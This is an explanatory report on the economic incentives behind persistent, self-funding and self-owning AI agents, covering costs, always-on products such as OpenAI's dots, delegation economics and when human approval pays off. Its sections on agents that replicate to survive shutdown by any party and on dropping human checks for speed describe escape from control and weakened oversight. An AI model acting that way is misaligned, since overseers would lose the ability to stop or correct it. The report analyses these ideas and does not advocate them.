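# Commercial incentives toward persistent, self-sustaining AI agents

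## What is a persistent, self-sustaining AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps toward a goal without a prompt for each. An agent is persistent if it carries its memory and goals from one task to the next. It is self-sustaining if it earns enough to cover its running costs. Companies already sell persistent agents. Self-sustaining agents are mostly experiments so far, and they are often associated with the more radical idea of software that has no owner and keeps whatever it earns.

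An agent runs in a loop. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, sends the model its task and the history so far. The model replies with text and usually a request to use a tool, for instance to search the web, read a file or run a program. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit.

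### What an agent costs, and who pays

Providers charge by the model token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, for both what a model reads and what it writes. Because the harness resends the history at every step, customers pay for the same text repeatedly. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many model tokens as a chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a single-answer coding puzzle. Most of the cost came from text the models read.

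The cost is also hard to predict, and the customer pays it whether or not the task succeeds. The most expensive of the four runs on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many model tokens as another. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to predict their own token use, the predictions were systematically too low and correlated weakly with actual use (0.39 at best).

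An agent costs little to run for a single session. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for its Claude models, gives the example of an hour-long coding session on Claude Opus 5 that costs $0.705: $0.25 to read 50,000 model tokens, $0.375 to write 15,000, and $0.08 for the hosted session. An agent running nonstop at this rate would cost about $17 a day, or a little over $6,000 a year. Demanding work would probably cost more, because two of the models in the software study averaged more than 1.5 million model tokens per problem, though providers discount text that a model has recently read.

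Anthropic charges the session fee only while the agent is working, so an idle agent on a service like this costs almost nothing. But a rented server costs money even when the agent is idle, and the host closes the account when the money runs out.

Somebody therefore has to keep paying, and today that is nearly always an employer or a customer. In *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, Landymore (2026) reports that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said computing for Catanzaro's team costs far more than its employees do. The same article says that by April, engineers at Uber had used up the company's AI budget for all of 2026. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how an agent used by Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, wasted that amount in one weekend.

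That agent's sponsor was Maxio rather than Jenkins. A sponsor is the person or company that pays an agent's costs and can stop it. The owner is whoever is entitled to the agent's earnings after costs. The sponsor and the owner are usually the same party, which is one reason people rarely distinguish them.

### Four properties

Persistence, control of a budget, revenue and independence are separate traits. An agent can persist, control a budget or earn revenue while someone still owns it. The following hypothetical cases illustrate this.

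Suppose a hospital pharmacy has an agent that monitors its stock. The agent keeps a record of last winter's shortages, starts up when a shelf runs low and messages the pharmacist. It might run for years without handling any money. Real products already work this way. The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into an always-on AI agent* describes a coding agent that reacts to chat messages and monitoring alerts while its user is away, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes hosted agents that work toward an outcome the customer defines and send a notification when they finish. Persistence in this sense does not imply resistance to shutdown, since the pharmacist can switch the stock agent off at any time.

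Suppose a couple gives an agent $1,500 and asks it to book a weekend in Lisbon. The agent compares flights, pays for one, books a hotel and then shuts down permanently. It controlled a budget for twenty minutes, but it earned no money and kept no memory of the task.

An agent can generate revenue without being persistent or having a budget. For example, a translator might set up a web page that sells menu translations produced by an agent for $5 each. Customers pay into the translator's bank account, and the translator pays the model bill. The agent never holds the money, and it starts afresh with each menu.

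A telephone company's billing agent could combine all three. It could run all year, keep a file on every customer, buy credit checks from a monthly budget, and collect late fees worth ten times what it costs to run. The agent would be self-sustaining, but the company would still own it, keep the surplus, and be able to delete it at any time.

An independent agent lacks a sponsor, an owner, or both. For example, a programmer might write an agent that sells weather forecasts to sailors, give it a cryptocurrency wallet (software that holds the keys to the money) that only the agent can use, and leave it to run on its own. The agent would use its proceeds to buy more computing, and would stop running if the forecasts didn't sell. This would be a self-owning agent, one whose surplus goes to no person or company. An agent without an owner can still have a sponsor, since a charitable fund could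 pay its bills even if it earned nothing.

### The ladder of Qu and colleagues

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, divide the path from ordinary software to full independence into four levels. At Level 1, "tool-assisted", the agent can carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and means of payment, and can shut it down by stopping the process or withdrawing its credentials. Nearly every agent in commercial use is at this level. At Level 2, "economically self-sustained", the agent holds and spends funds itself and can expect to earn enough to cover its costs. It still depends on a particular host or account, so whoever runs that host can shut it down however much money it has. At Level 3, "replication-persistent", the agent can re-establish itself elsewhere, so it can survive the loss of one copy. At Level 4, "fully self-sovereign", it also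 revises its own strategies and code as conditions change, and no longer needs its developer.

Qu and colleagues use "persistence" to mean the ability to survive a shutdown by any single party. That is a much stronger property than the memory and continuity of the pharmacy's stock agent, and readers who confuse the two senses will find the commercial trend more alarming than it is.

The threshold for Level 2 is a break-even condition:

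$$\mathbb{E}[\text{revenue}] \geq \text{inference} + \text{tools} + \text{cloud} + \text{transactions} + \text{retries}$$

The left side is revenue over a chosen period, such as a week, and is an expected value because future revenue is uncertain. The right side is operating cost over the same period. The inference term is the price of running the model, which is $0.625 of the $0.705 total in Anthropic's example. The tool term covers outside services, such as web search, which costs one cent per search through Anthropic. The cloud term covers servers and storage, and includes the $0.08 session fee. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card in force from 31 August, lists the same fee. The transaction term covers fees for cryptocurrency payments, which an agent that pays with a company credit card does not incur.

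The retry term covers failed calls and work that the agent had to redo. The inference and tool terms must therefore cover only useful calls, or failed calls would be counted twice. The retry term is the hardest to estimate. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, had a language model mark every passage in agents' records that could be removed without losing useful work, then checked a sample by deleting passages and letting the agent continue. Across six current models, about 18% of the output was waste. On more than 45% of tasks, one agent wasted more output than another agent needed to solve the whole task. Some of this waste came from the harness. Three harnesses started software tasks in the wrong programming environment, and the agents then ran into the same errors repeatedly.

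Waste in this sense only roughly approximates the retry term. It includes padding and repetition, which are not failures, and it misses some futile work. When Zeng and colleagues cut off the agents' internet access, the agents kept trying to reach resources that were no longer there, and the judging model rated many of these attempts as reasonable. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that failed attempts cost more than successful ones. Trying to save money can also raise the bill. In one experiment the paper cites, removing 38% of the text that tools returned increased the bill by 7%, because the agent spent extra turns looking for the missing text.

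An agent's profit depends heavily on how often its attempts end in a sale. Suppose an agent sells market summaries at $2 each, and every attempt costs $0.705, as in Anthropic's example. If half the attempts end in a sale, each sale costs $1.41 to produce and the agent makes 59 cents. If only one in five does, each sale costs about $3.53 and the agent loses money on every customer. The agent breaks even at a success rate of about 35%. Even if the price of model tokens halved, a sufficiently unreliable agent would still lose money.

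The condition omits the developer's labour, taxes and starting capital, and an agent that breaks even on average can still go bankrupt in a bad month unless it has reserves. It also doesn't specify where any surplus goes. Qu and colleagues sketch arrangements in which the developer continues to take a share, so even a Level 4 agent might have an owner. Their ladder classifies agents by who pays for them and who can stop them, so ownership has to be settled separately.

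*The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that transact over blockchains, treats dependence on human sponsors as a defect. Its remedy is an agent that automatically divides its revenue among computing, model access and hiring other agents. But dependence is a defect only from some points of view, since a telephone company finds its billing agent worth having because the agent depends on the company.

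### Software that owns itself: the early proposals

The idea is older than language models and a decade older than Bitcoin. In *autonomous agents*, a January 1998 message to a mailing list of privacy-minded programmers, the cryptographer Adam Back proposed a market in processor time, bandwidth and disk space where programs could cover their own costs. Such a program might send its profits to its creator or spend them on spreading further. Back also asked whether anyone would let such a program run on their machine, since it might be paying for access in order to break into other machines.

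Bitcoin supplied a form of money that a program could hold without a bank. Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* credits the first description of a Bitcoin-using agent to a 2011 forum post by a user named julz, which the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell then elaborated. In Maxwell's *StorJ* (2011), the agent is a file-sharing site. A customer sends enough bitcoin to cover a day's hosting and one download. Further hosting and downloads reduce the balance, and the site deletes a file if its balance stays negative too long. The site uses its revenue to rent servers and opens new branches when it can afford to.

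StorJ could not find new hosts on its own, so Maxwell had it buy that knowledge from people. An investor would propose a host and put up the full cost of starting a branch there. If the branch succeeded, it would repay the investor with interest and then take control of itself. The investor would hold a loan and no shares, so the interest would be the reason to fund software they would not own. Many later proposals are vaguer about why anyone would provide the money.

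Mike Hearn, another Bitcoin developer and a former Google engineer, presented the idea to a wider audience in a talk at Edinburgh's Turing Festival on 23 August 2013. *The Future of Money* (Duivestein, 2014) describes it as a talk about machines with their own wallets. Hearn's best-known example, described in the 2015 BBC interview *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, is a driverless taxi that bids for passengers, pays for its own fuel, insurance and repairs, and hires programmers to improve its code. Its software would limit profits to a small reserve. Cars with spare money would pool it to order new ones from a factory, and each new car would repay a "birth loan" from its earnings. A car that could not find enough work would run out of fuel and be salvaged.

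Hearn offered this as a thought experiment. In the same interview, David Bailey, who studied the car industry at Aston Business School, objected on economic grounds. He expected large fleets to out-compete self-owning cars because they could build and buy more cheaply than any single car could. Hearn did not really disagree, and expected Google, Uber and Lyft to dominate.

Language models make the agents in these proposals more capable but add an operating cost. The Bitcoin Wiki page raised the concern that agents, being simple programs, would be easy to swindle and would have to buy every improvement from humans. A modern agent can write code, read a contract and answer a customer. It also has to pay for model inference, which StorJ did not need because it was a file server.

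### A question that evidence can answer

For each of the four properties, we can ask whether someone with money gains by building it. This is a better question than whether markets "want" autonomous agents, which is too vague to settle.

There is a commercial incentive for persistence if customers will pay more for an agent that keeps running, and the extra they pay exceeds the extra running costs. There is an incentive to give an agent control of a budget if sponsors save more by not approving each purchase than they lose on bad ones. There is an incentive to have an agent earn revenue if its revenue exceeds all the costs in the break-even condition, including those of failed attempts.

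Independence is harder to explain by commercial incentives, because the people best placed to build an independent agent would have to give up its profits. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent that relies less on any one platform is less exposed to suspended accounts and changed rules, and so may earn more in the long run. That gives a developer a reason to spread an agent across several platforms, but the developer could still keep the profits. Qu and colleagues add that some people would release an ownerless agent as an experiment, which is probably true but isn't a market force. The test for independence is whether anyone provides an agent's initial funding for profit and then gives up every claim beyond the repayment of a loan.

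## Why do companies sell agents that keep running between tasks?

Companies have commercialized persistence more than the other three properties. They sell it as always-on agents, which keep their state between runs and start work in response to events, timers or a user's messages. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each released one between 8 September and 21 October 2026, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (2026). Customers might pay enough extra to cover the running costs, or the companies might benefit less directly.

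### The products of 2026

A year earlier, in Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Isa Fulford of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that users had to start every agent task themselves, and that agents should later do things for people without being asked. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business at the time, pointed out in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that a chat user has to give specific instructions and know what the AI can do. This is a commercial problem because a customer who can't think of anything to ask doesn't use the product much.

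Always-on agents became widely known in early 2026 through OpenClaw, an open-source program, according to Hahnekamp's *Quantized AI 26/09* (2026). People talked to it through messaging apps, and it could work in the background or on a schedule. It runs with all the permissions of the person who starts it, so it can delete any file that person can. Meta released its personal agent Muse in the US on 8 September. Muse runs on a dedicated computer in the cloud. Most uses are free, and Meta sells subscriptions to heavier users, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026).

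OpenAI released its own version, called dots, on 29 September. Each dot has a cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, as Keverenge notes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). A dot keeps the user's goals, the preferences it has learned from feedback and the context of earlier work, and that context carries over when the user moves from ChatGPT to the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. A message, a phone call or activity in a connected app can start a dot. Inside OpenAI, dots begin investigating as soon as someone reports a bug in the company's Slack. A dot with no assignment looks for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research.

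Whether the dot needs approval depends on what it is trying to do. During proactive research it can read the user's apps but can't send messages or change anything. Actions that could affect accounts or share information must pass a check called auto-review, Riley reports, and a monitoring system can halt the dot. The user must approve each purchase, according to oaoage's *dots* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television whose price drops by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy, then waits for the user's approval before requesting a refund.

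Personal users at first needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, to get a dot, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026). On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to Plus, which costs $20 a month. Plus subscribers pay no extra fee, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026), but the Free and Go plans don't include a dot. OpenAI also switched the default for Enterprise customers from off to on, and will start billing them for dots on 14 January 2027.

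Companies can also buy agents that persist in more limited ways. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) introduce team tasks, which are recurring jobs that start on a schedule or a trigger. Any authorised colleague can update the instructions, so the job doesn't depend on one employee. In July, OpenAI (2026) launched Presence for a limited number of large companies. It answers customers' calls and chats, and each company decides what it can do, which actions need approval and when a person should take over. OpenAI is still piloting specialist agents, which have their own login credentials for a single job such as processing invoices. Anthropic's agent, Claude Duet, is still a research preview.

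### How an always-on agent works

An always-on agent is inactive most of the time. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which an event arrives, the agent does its work, saves a record of it and becomes inactive again. Each stretch of work is a "run", and the transcript of messages and tool calls is a "session". While the agent is inactive, nothing calls the model, so the customer pays for no model tokens. Five parts surround the basic loop: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

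The pharmacy agent that watches for shortages can illustrate all five. Suppose the hospital's supply of saline falls below 40 bags. The stock system automatically sends a message to the event inbox. One small program writes the message to a list in a database, and another, the worker, picks it up and starts a run.

Anthropic warns against having the stock system call the agent directly, although that would be simpler. Two messages arriving together could start two runs that both order the same delivery, and a message could be lost if the server crashed. If messages go on a list instead, the worker can discard duplicates and return to anything it did not finish.

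Timers start the agent without an outside event, for example at seven every Monday morning to check expiry dates. The schedule has to be in permanent storage. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* explains that on the company's hosting service, saved schedules survive a shutdown but timers in working memory are lost.

Memory is necessary because each new session starts blank, as Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents*. The agent can't reread everything it has ever done, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text and its performance declines well before it reaches that limit. So the harness loads a selection, such as the agent's notes on last winter's saline shortage.

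Permissions limit what the agent can do during the run. The pharmacy might let it read stock levels and draft orders, but require the pharmacist's approval to send one. The outbox delivers the result, here a message with the draft order attached. The agent then records that it is waiting for an answer, and the run ends. The pharmacist's reply the next morning enters the inbox as a new event and starts another run.

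The agent therefore persists as a set of records, not as a running mind or program. Cloudflare calls its agents "durable identities, not always-on processes". In *Autonomous agents that sleep*, the developer veelenga describes a similar design, in which an ordinary program stays on, holds the records and calls the agent for one short turn per event. The vendor can replace the model while the agent keeps its history. OpenAI plans to move dots from GPT-6 Astra to the newer GPT-6.1 Terra, according to Faisal.

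Sleep also makes these agents affordable. At the hourly rate in Anthropic's coding example, an agent that worked 15 minutes a day would cost about $5.30 over 30 days, roughly 1% of the cost of running it nonstop. But each run has a minimum cost because the model has to reread its notes. At the same prices, reading 20,000 tokens of notes costs 10 cents, so an agent that woke every five minutes would spend almost $29 a day rereading them, before any discount for recently read text.

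Models are also getting cheaper, which Anthropic cites as one reason for the resurgence of always-on agents, along with better judgement about when to check in with the user. Anthropic reports that moving from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 cut the cost of each solved task by 78% on one benchmark of long coding tasks, and cut costs by 40% on typical work. The same budget therefore covers about 4.5 times as many of the long tasks, but only about 1.7 times as many typical ones. The larger figure is relevant to an agent that works all night on a software project. The pharmacy agent mostly does short jobs at long intervals, so the smaller figure is probably a better guide to its costs.

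### What buyers gain

The most obvious benefit to buyers is that they don't have to keep explaining the same project to the agent. Osmani quotes Anthropic's comparison of an agent without memory to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, with each new engineer knowing nothing about the previous shift.

Always-on agents only partly spare users from repeating themselves. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system that updates ChatGPT's memory automatically. Digital Applied's *ChatGPT 'Dreaming V3' Memory* (2026) reports that factual recall in OpenAI's evaluation rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8%, which still leaves about one fact in six for the user to repeat or correct. Some people don't want the memory at all. When OpenAI released Pulse, an earlier feature in which ChatGPT prompts the user, Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) noted complaints that persistent memory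 made the chatbot feel intrusive.

The other benefit is work that the buyer did not think to request. One early tester's dot found that the tester had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for approval to send it. One recovered invoice could pay for months of a $20 subscription. But OpenAI chose which examples to publicise, and those examples don't show how many useless suggestions a user has to read for each good one. Axios compared proactive chatbots to Clippy, the Microsoft Office assistant notorious for interrupting people.

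Presence provides firmer evidence that an agent can become more valuable the longer a company uses it. It runs OpenAI's own English-language phone support line, where it resolves 75% of issues without a person. After launch, OpenAI's coding agent Codex analyzed the recorded calls and proposed changes, which staff could test and approve. In ten days, the changes reduced the share of calls that went to a person by 15 percentage points. Such gains give a company a reason to keep an agent rather than start again with a new one, although these came from supervised revisions to the agent's setup and don't show that an agent improves just by accumulating memories.

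Current prices don't show how much people would pay for persistence, because consumers now pay little or nothing extra for it. Dots are sold only as part of subscriptions that people already have for other reasons, and the price of the cheapest plan that includes one fell from $100 to $20 a month in about nine weeks. Meta gives most of Muse away. A better test will come in January, when OpenAI's Enterprise customers have to decide whether dots are worth a separate charge.

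### What sellers gain from usage

If persistence adds nothing to a Plus subscriber's bill, OpenAI needs another reason to offer it, and one possibility is revenue from customers who pay by use. A person can type only so many messages in a day, but a five-minute timer starts 288 runs, each of which adds to these customers' bills. Developers who build agents on Anthropic's platform pay this way, and so do some large organisations. OpenAI charges its Enterprise customers for ChatGPT for Word by the model token, at the same rates that developers pay.

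Model companies can also sell the infrastructure that agents run on. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* argues that developers spend too much time on security, permissions and managing state, and offers to handle these through the company's hosted service. Anthropic also reports that customers have begun asking how to add always-on agents to their own products. Anthropic has a commercial interest in reporting this demand, but the report is consistent with what the company has chosen to build.

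A flat subscription reverses the incentive, because once a user has paid $20, every extra run costs the seller money. At the rate in Anthropic's example, $20 buys about 28 hours of work, or slightly less than an hour a day. OpenAI's costs are surely different, but it has the same problem, so it limits how much each plan includes. Its Pro plans cost $100, $200 or $500 a month, and the most expensive has the largest allowance. An always-on agent could therefore increase revenue by using up the allowance on a cheaper plan, which gives the user a reason to upgrade.

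So far OpenAI has been more inclined to give usage away. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that dots would not count towards plan allowances for their first month. In late October the company doubled the allowances for its work and coding agents on the $100 and $500 plans, and cancelled a reduction it had announced for the $200 plan. It had already cut the price of voice conversations for some Enterprise customers from 5 credits a minute to 1.25. Oaoage reports that the allowance for dots is still temporarily larger than normal. This looks more like an attempt to attract customers, while Meta and Anthropic are trying to do the same, than an attempt to earn as much as possible from each run.

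If the cost of a long task falls by 78% and the seller passes on the saving, customers have to run about 4.5 times as many tasks to spend as much as before. People may not think of that many tasks on their own, but an agent that looks for work could find them. This may be part of the reason that model companies promote always-on agents while model prices are falling.

### Memory as a switching cost

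Sellers may also hope that memory will keep customers from leaving. After six months, an agent might know a family's budget, its dentist and which emails to ignore, and a competitor's agent would have to learn all of this again. Economists call this a switching cost, and it lets a supplier raise prices somewhat, or improve its product more slowly, without losing existing customers.

How hard it is to switch depends on what users can take with them. Text is fairly easy to move. OpenAI lets people export their conversations, and gives employees seven days to do so when their organisation requires them to give up a personal account. Anthropic's website has an "Import to Claude" link to a tool for importing memory. A company that wants its competitors' customers has a strong incentive to build such a tool. But conversations are only the material from which an agent's memory is made. OpenAI's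 June update replaced ChatGPT's list of saved memories with an automatic synthesis, which is probably harder for a user to check and copy than a list.

Much of an agent's value is in its setup, which is harder to move than text. A user who leaves OpenAI has to reconnect each app, recreate the standing tasks and decide again which actions need approval. A company that shares team tasks has to do this for whole departments. Even customers who stay may have to redo some of this work. OpenAI plans to retire custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with saved instructions, for most affected Enterprise customers on 11 December, and is asking them to migrate to plugins. It provides a migration path, perhaps because a customer who has to rebuild everything anyway might also consider competitors.

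Open-source software weakens the lock-in. Shortly after OpenAI announced dots, the company CopilotKit released an open-source alternative called OpenDots. Hahnekamp also describes Pi, a coding agent that works with models from several vendors. A company that keeps the event inbox and the memory in its own database can change models without losing either. OpenAI seems to have noticed the demand for this. In a limited preview, it lets Plus and Pro subscribers use their ChatGPT allowance in other companies' apps, which gives them more choice of software while they continue to pay OpenAI.

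It is plausible that memory will make customers stay, and sellers have good reason to act on that prediction, but there is little evidence yet from customers' behaviour. The best test would be to compare cancellation rates between people with an always-on agent and similar people without one. It's too early to do that, because Dots are less than ten weeks old and most Plus subscribers got access only this week.

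### Who pays, and who can stop the agent

Each of these commercial agents has a sponsor. A dot's user can pause it at any time, as Thesis9 notes, and can open its cloud computer to see what it is doing. A separate screen lists what the dot is watching and working on, and lets the user delete tasks. OpenAI can also stop a dot. This is Level 1, the lowest level on the ladder of Qu and colleagues.

The customer also gets any money the agent brings in. If the publication pays the forgotten invoice, the money goes to the tester. OpenAI suggests that a dot could help someone build a website for a side business and then keep looking for leads. The dot might help bring in far more than the $20 subscription, but the business would belong to the subscriber, who would have no reason to let the dot keep the profits.

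These agents still depend on their customers, although some planned features will make them look more independent. Keverenge reports that dots will soon have their own email addresses, and OpenAI's specialist agents already have their own identities in the pilots. An employer sets up a specialist agent for one defined job and can withdraw its access when the job ends. A subscriber who stops paying loses their dot, even if it has brought in money, because the Free plan doesn't include one.

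## When does it pay to let an agent decide without asking?

An always-on agent that needs approval for every action works only as fast as someone answers it. If the hospital's stock agent drafts an order at midnight, the order waits until the pharmacist wakes up. Approval takes a person's time, and the delay sometimes does harm. The sponsor has to weigh both against the mistakes that a person would catch. Economists worked on this problem long before AI agents existed, usually with managers or regulators in mind.

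### Restricting a delegate's choices

The classic treatment is *On The Theory of Delegation*, which the economist Bengt Holmström wrote around 1980. A principal hands a decision to a delegate who knows more about the situation but has somewhat different preferences. The principal can't use bonuses or fines to correct for this, and can only limit the delegate's options. Holmström considered limits in the form of a range, such as any amount up to $900. The principal should allow a wider range if the delegate is better informed or if the two sides' preferences are closer. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) later showed that a simple range is the best rule when they are sufficiently aligned.

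An invented example shows where the limit should go. Suppose a company lets a manager set the weekly advertising budget. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and only the manager knows it, but the manager always wants to spend $100 too much. If the harm from a wrong amount grows with the square of the error, the company should set a cap of $900. The cap makes a difference only in weeks when the right amount is above $800, because in other weeks the manager doesn't want to spend as much as $900. In the weeks when it does make a difference, the right amount averages $900. More generally, if the manager wants to overspend by $b$ dollars, the best cap $c$ equals the average right amount in the weeks when it binds:

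$$c = \frac{(c - b) + 1000}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad c = 1000 - b$$

A manager who wanted to overspend by $300 would get a cap of $700. A manager who wanted to overspend by $500 would hit the cap every week, so the company might as well set the budget itself.

When a delegate makes two decisions, separate caps may not be the best rule. According to *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022), the principal can let the delegate go further on one decision in exchange for moderation on the other. A combined budget for advertising and travel works roughly like this, since every dollar spent on one leaves less for the other.

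The theory suits AI agents because a sponsor can't motivate them with money. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents, unlike human ones, get no utility from being paid. Limits on what the agent can do therefore matter more than they would for an employee on commission.

But a cap doesn't help if the delegate's preferences don't depend on the facts. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) gives the example of financial advisers who recommend whichever product pays them the highest commission. Such an adviser picks the same end of whatever range the client allows, so the client gains nothing from the adviser's knowledge. The paper instead favours a veto, where the delegate proposes an option and the principal either accepts it or takes a fallback. A shopping agent supplied by a shop might have this bias, so its user should probably keep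 approving purchases even if the agent is very capable.

### Formal and real authority

A veto is useful only if the person who holds it knows enough to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a proposal usually approves it, for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate then has the real authority, even though the boss could have refused.

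In their model, the boss learns enough to judge the options with probability $E$, and the subordinate does so with probability $e$. The boss's favourite option is worth $B$ to the boss. The subordinate's favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to the boss on average, where $\alpha$ is at most 1 and measures how well their interests match. Leaving aside the cost of becoming informed, a boss who keeps formal authority can expect

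$$E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

because an informed boss picks their own favourite, and an uninformed boss accepts the subordinate's proposal if there is one. A boss who gives formal authority away can expect

$$e\,\alpha B + (1-e)\,E B$$

The difference between the two is the value of being able to overrule the subordinate, if both sides stay as well informed as before:

$$E\,e\,(1-\alpha)\,B$$

Formal authority therefore matters only when both sides are informed and disagree. Suppose a manager has time to understand one proposal in ten, the agent understands nine in ten, and $\alpha$ is 0.95. On a decision worth $1,000, the right to overrule the agent is worth $4.50, about the cost of a few minutes of the manager's time.

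Aghion and Tirole find two benefits of giving formal authority away. Subordinates put more effort into finding good options if the boss can't overrule them, and people are more willing to take a job that gives them control over things they care about. Neither benefit applies well to AI agents. A sponsor who wants more effort can pay for more computing, and the agent doesn't need to be attracted to the job. The main remaining benefit is saving the sponsor time, which doesn't require giving up the right to intervene.

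One option is what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without approval, but the boss can review the action later and reverse it at some cost. The boss reverses it only when letting it stand would cost more. This works well for actions that are easy to undo, such as a delivery the pharmacist can cancel the next morning, but not for an email sent to every patient.

Real authority can also shift without anyone deciding to transfer it. In the model, bosses examine proposals less carefully when they have more subordinates or when a decision is urgent. A pharmacist who supervised 20 agents would have little time for each and would probably approve most drafts after a glance.

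### Will tools turn into agents?

Some writers on AI safety hoped that people could avoid the problem by using AI only for advice. Holden Karnofsky called this "tool" AI and gave the example of Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that such tools will lose to agents because people want to reach their destination, not just get directions to it, and waiting for a human to approve each step slows everything down.

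The second point rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process can speed up when only part of it improves. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the rest of the program can at most double its speed. The human therefore becomes more of a bottleneck as the AI gets faster. If an agent takes nine minutes to do a task and approval takes one, dropping the approval saves 10% of the time. Once the agent needs only one minute, dropping it saves half.

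Human review can also make results worse. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, the humans chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

Branwen argues more generally that an agent should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always decline to act and so can do anything a tool can do. As Branwen notes, this requires the agent to have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that condition is the argument's weakest point in practice. An agent that acts when it should have asked can do worse than a tool, so a sponsor has to judge the agent that is actually for sale rather than the best possible one.

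The bottleneck argument applies only where speed is valuable. A trading firm may lose a trade if it waits a second for approval, but a hospital that orders saline once a week loses almost nothing if the pharmacist takes three hours to approve the order. Even where speed matters, a firm can limit which actions an agent can take instead of approving each one, as high-frequency traders do. Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to persist.

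Shahidi and colleagues argue that delegation can be worthwhile even when speed doesn't matter. They start from the economist Ronald Coase's idea of transaction costs, the costs of using a market, such as finding out prices, negotiating and checking that the other side delivers. AI agents could do much of this work very cheaply. Some people will use an agent because it makes better decisions than they do, while others will accept equal or somewhat worse decisions because the agent saves them so much effort. An agent could also take on jobs that nobody would otherwise bother with, such as getting 20 quotes to fix a sink, but it would save little effort if the sink's owner had to approve each message.

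This argument assumes that the agent knows what its user wants. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and how quickly it sells, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the layout. They expect people to adopt agents sooner where preferences are simple. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes an extreme version of the problem, a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search for a match on people's behalf. If enough traits matter, a person does better by meeting two candidates than by sending a slightly inaccurate clone to search an unlimited number.

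Hadfield and Koh compare instructions to contracts, which can't cover every situation. Somebody therefore has to decide when an agent should fill a gap itself and when it should defer to a person. Hadfield and Koh don't assume that the person should always have the last word. They also discuss a model by Zhong in which each participant in a chain may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. In this model, the participant with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should go last.

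Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of a company's invoices are in the wrong category. An agent fixes 80% of the wrong ones and spoils 2% of the right ones, while a clerk fixes 60% and spoils 3%. The ratio of fix rate to spoil rate is therefore 40 for the agent and 20 for the clerk. The agent working alone leaves 3.8% of invoices wrong. Having the clerk check the agent's work raises this to 4.4%, while having the clerk go first and the agent last lowers it to 3.2%. Hadfield and Koh also cite a fact-checking experiment in which leaving the decision entirely to AI worked better than combining AI with humans. But this calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and a clerk who misses small errors but reliably spots a ruinous payment may still be worth having at the end.

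### When is a check worth its cost?

The sponsor's choice comes down to a simple comparison. Suppose that checking one of an agent's decisions takes $4 of a person's time and lowers the chance of a costly error by 2 percentage points. (These figures are also invented.) The check pays for itself only if

$$0.02 \times \text{cost of the error} > \$4$$

which means that the error would have to cost more than $200. If the check lowered the chance of an error by only 1 percentage point, the threshold would double to $400.

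The benefit of a check depends on how often the agent is wrong and how often the person notices. If the person catches half of all errors, a 2-point reduction corresponds to an agent that is wrong 4% of the time. The threshold rises as the agent improves:

| Agent's error rate | Reduction from a check | Checking pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 points | $200 |
| 2% | 1 point | $400 |
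| 0.4% | 0.2 points | $2,000 |
| 0.04% | 0.02 points | $20,000 |

The threshold also rises if the person stops paying attention, because the check then catches fewer errors. In that case the sponsor is paying $4 for an approval that makes the agent no safer, and would do better to improve the check or spend the money on something else.

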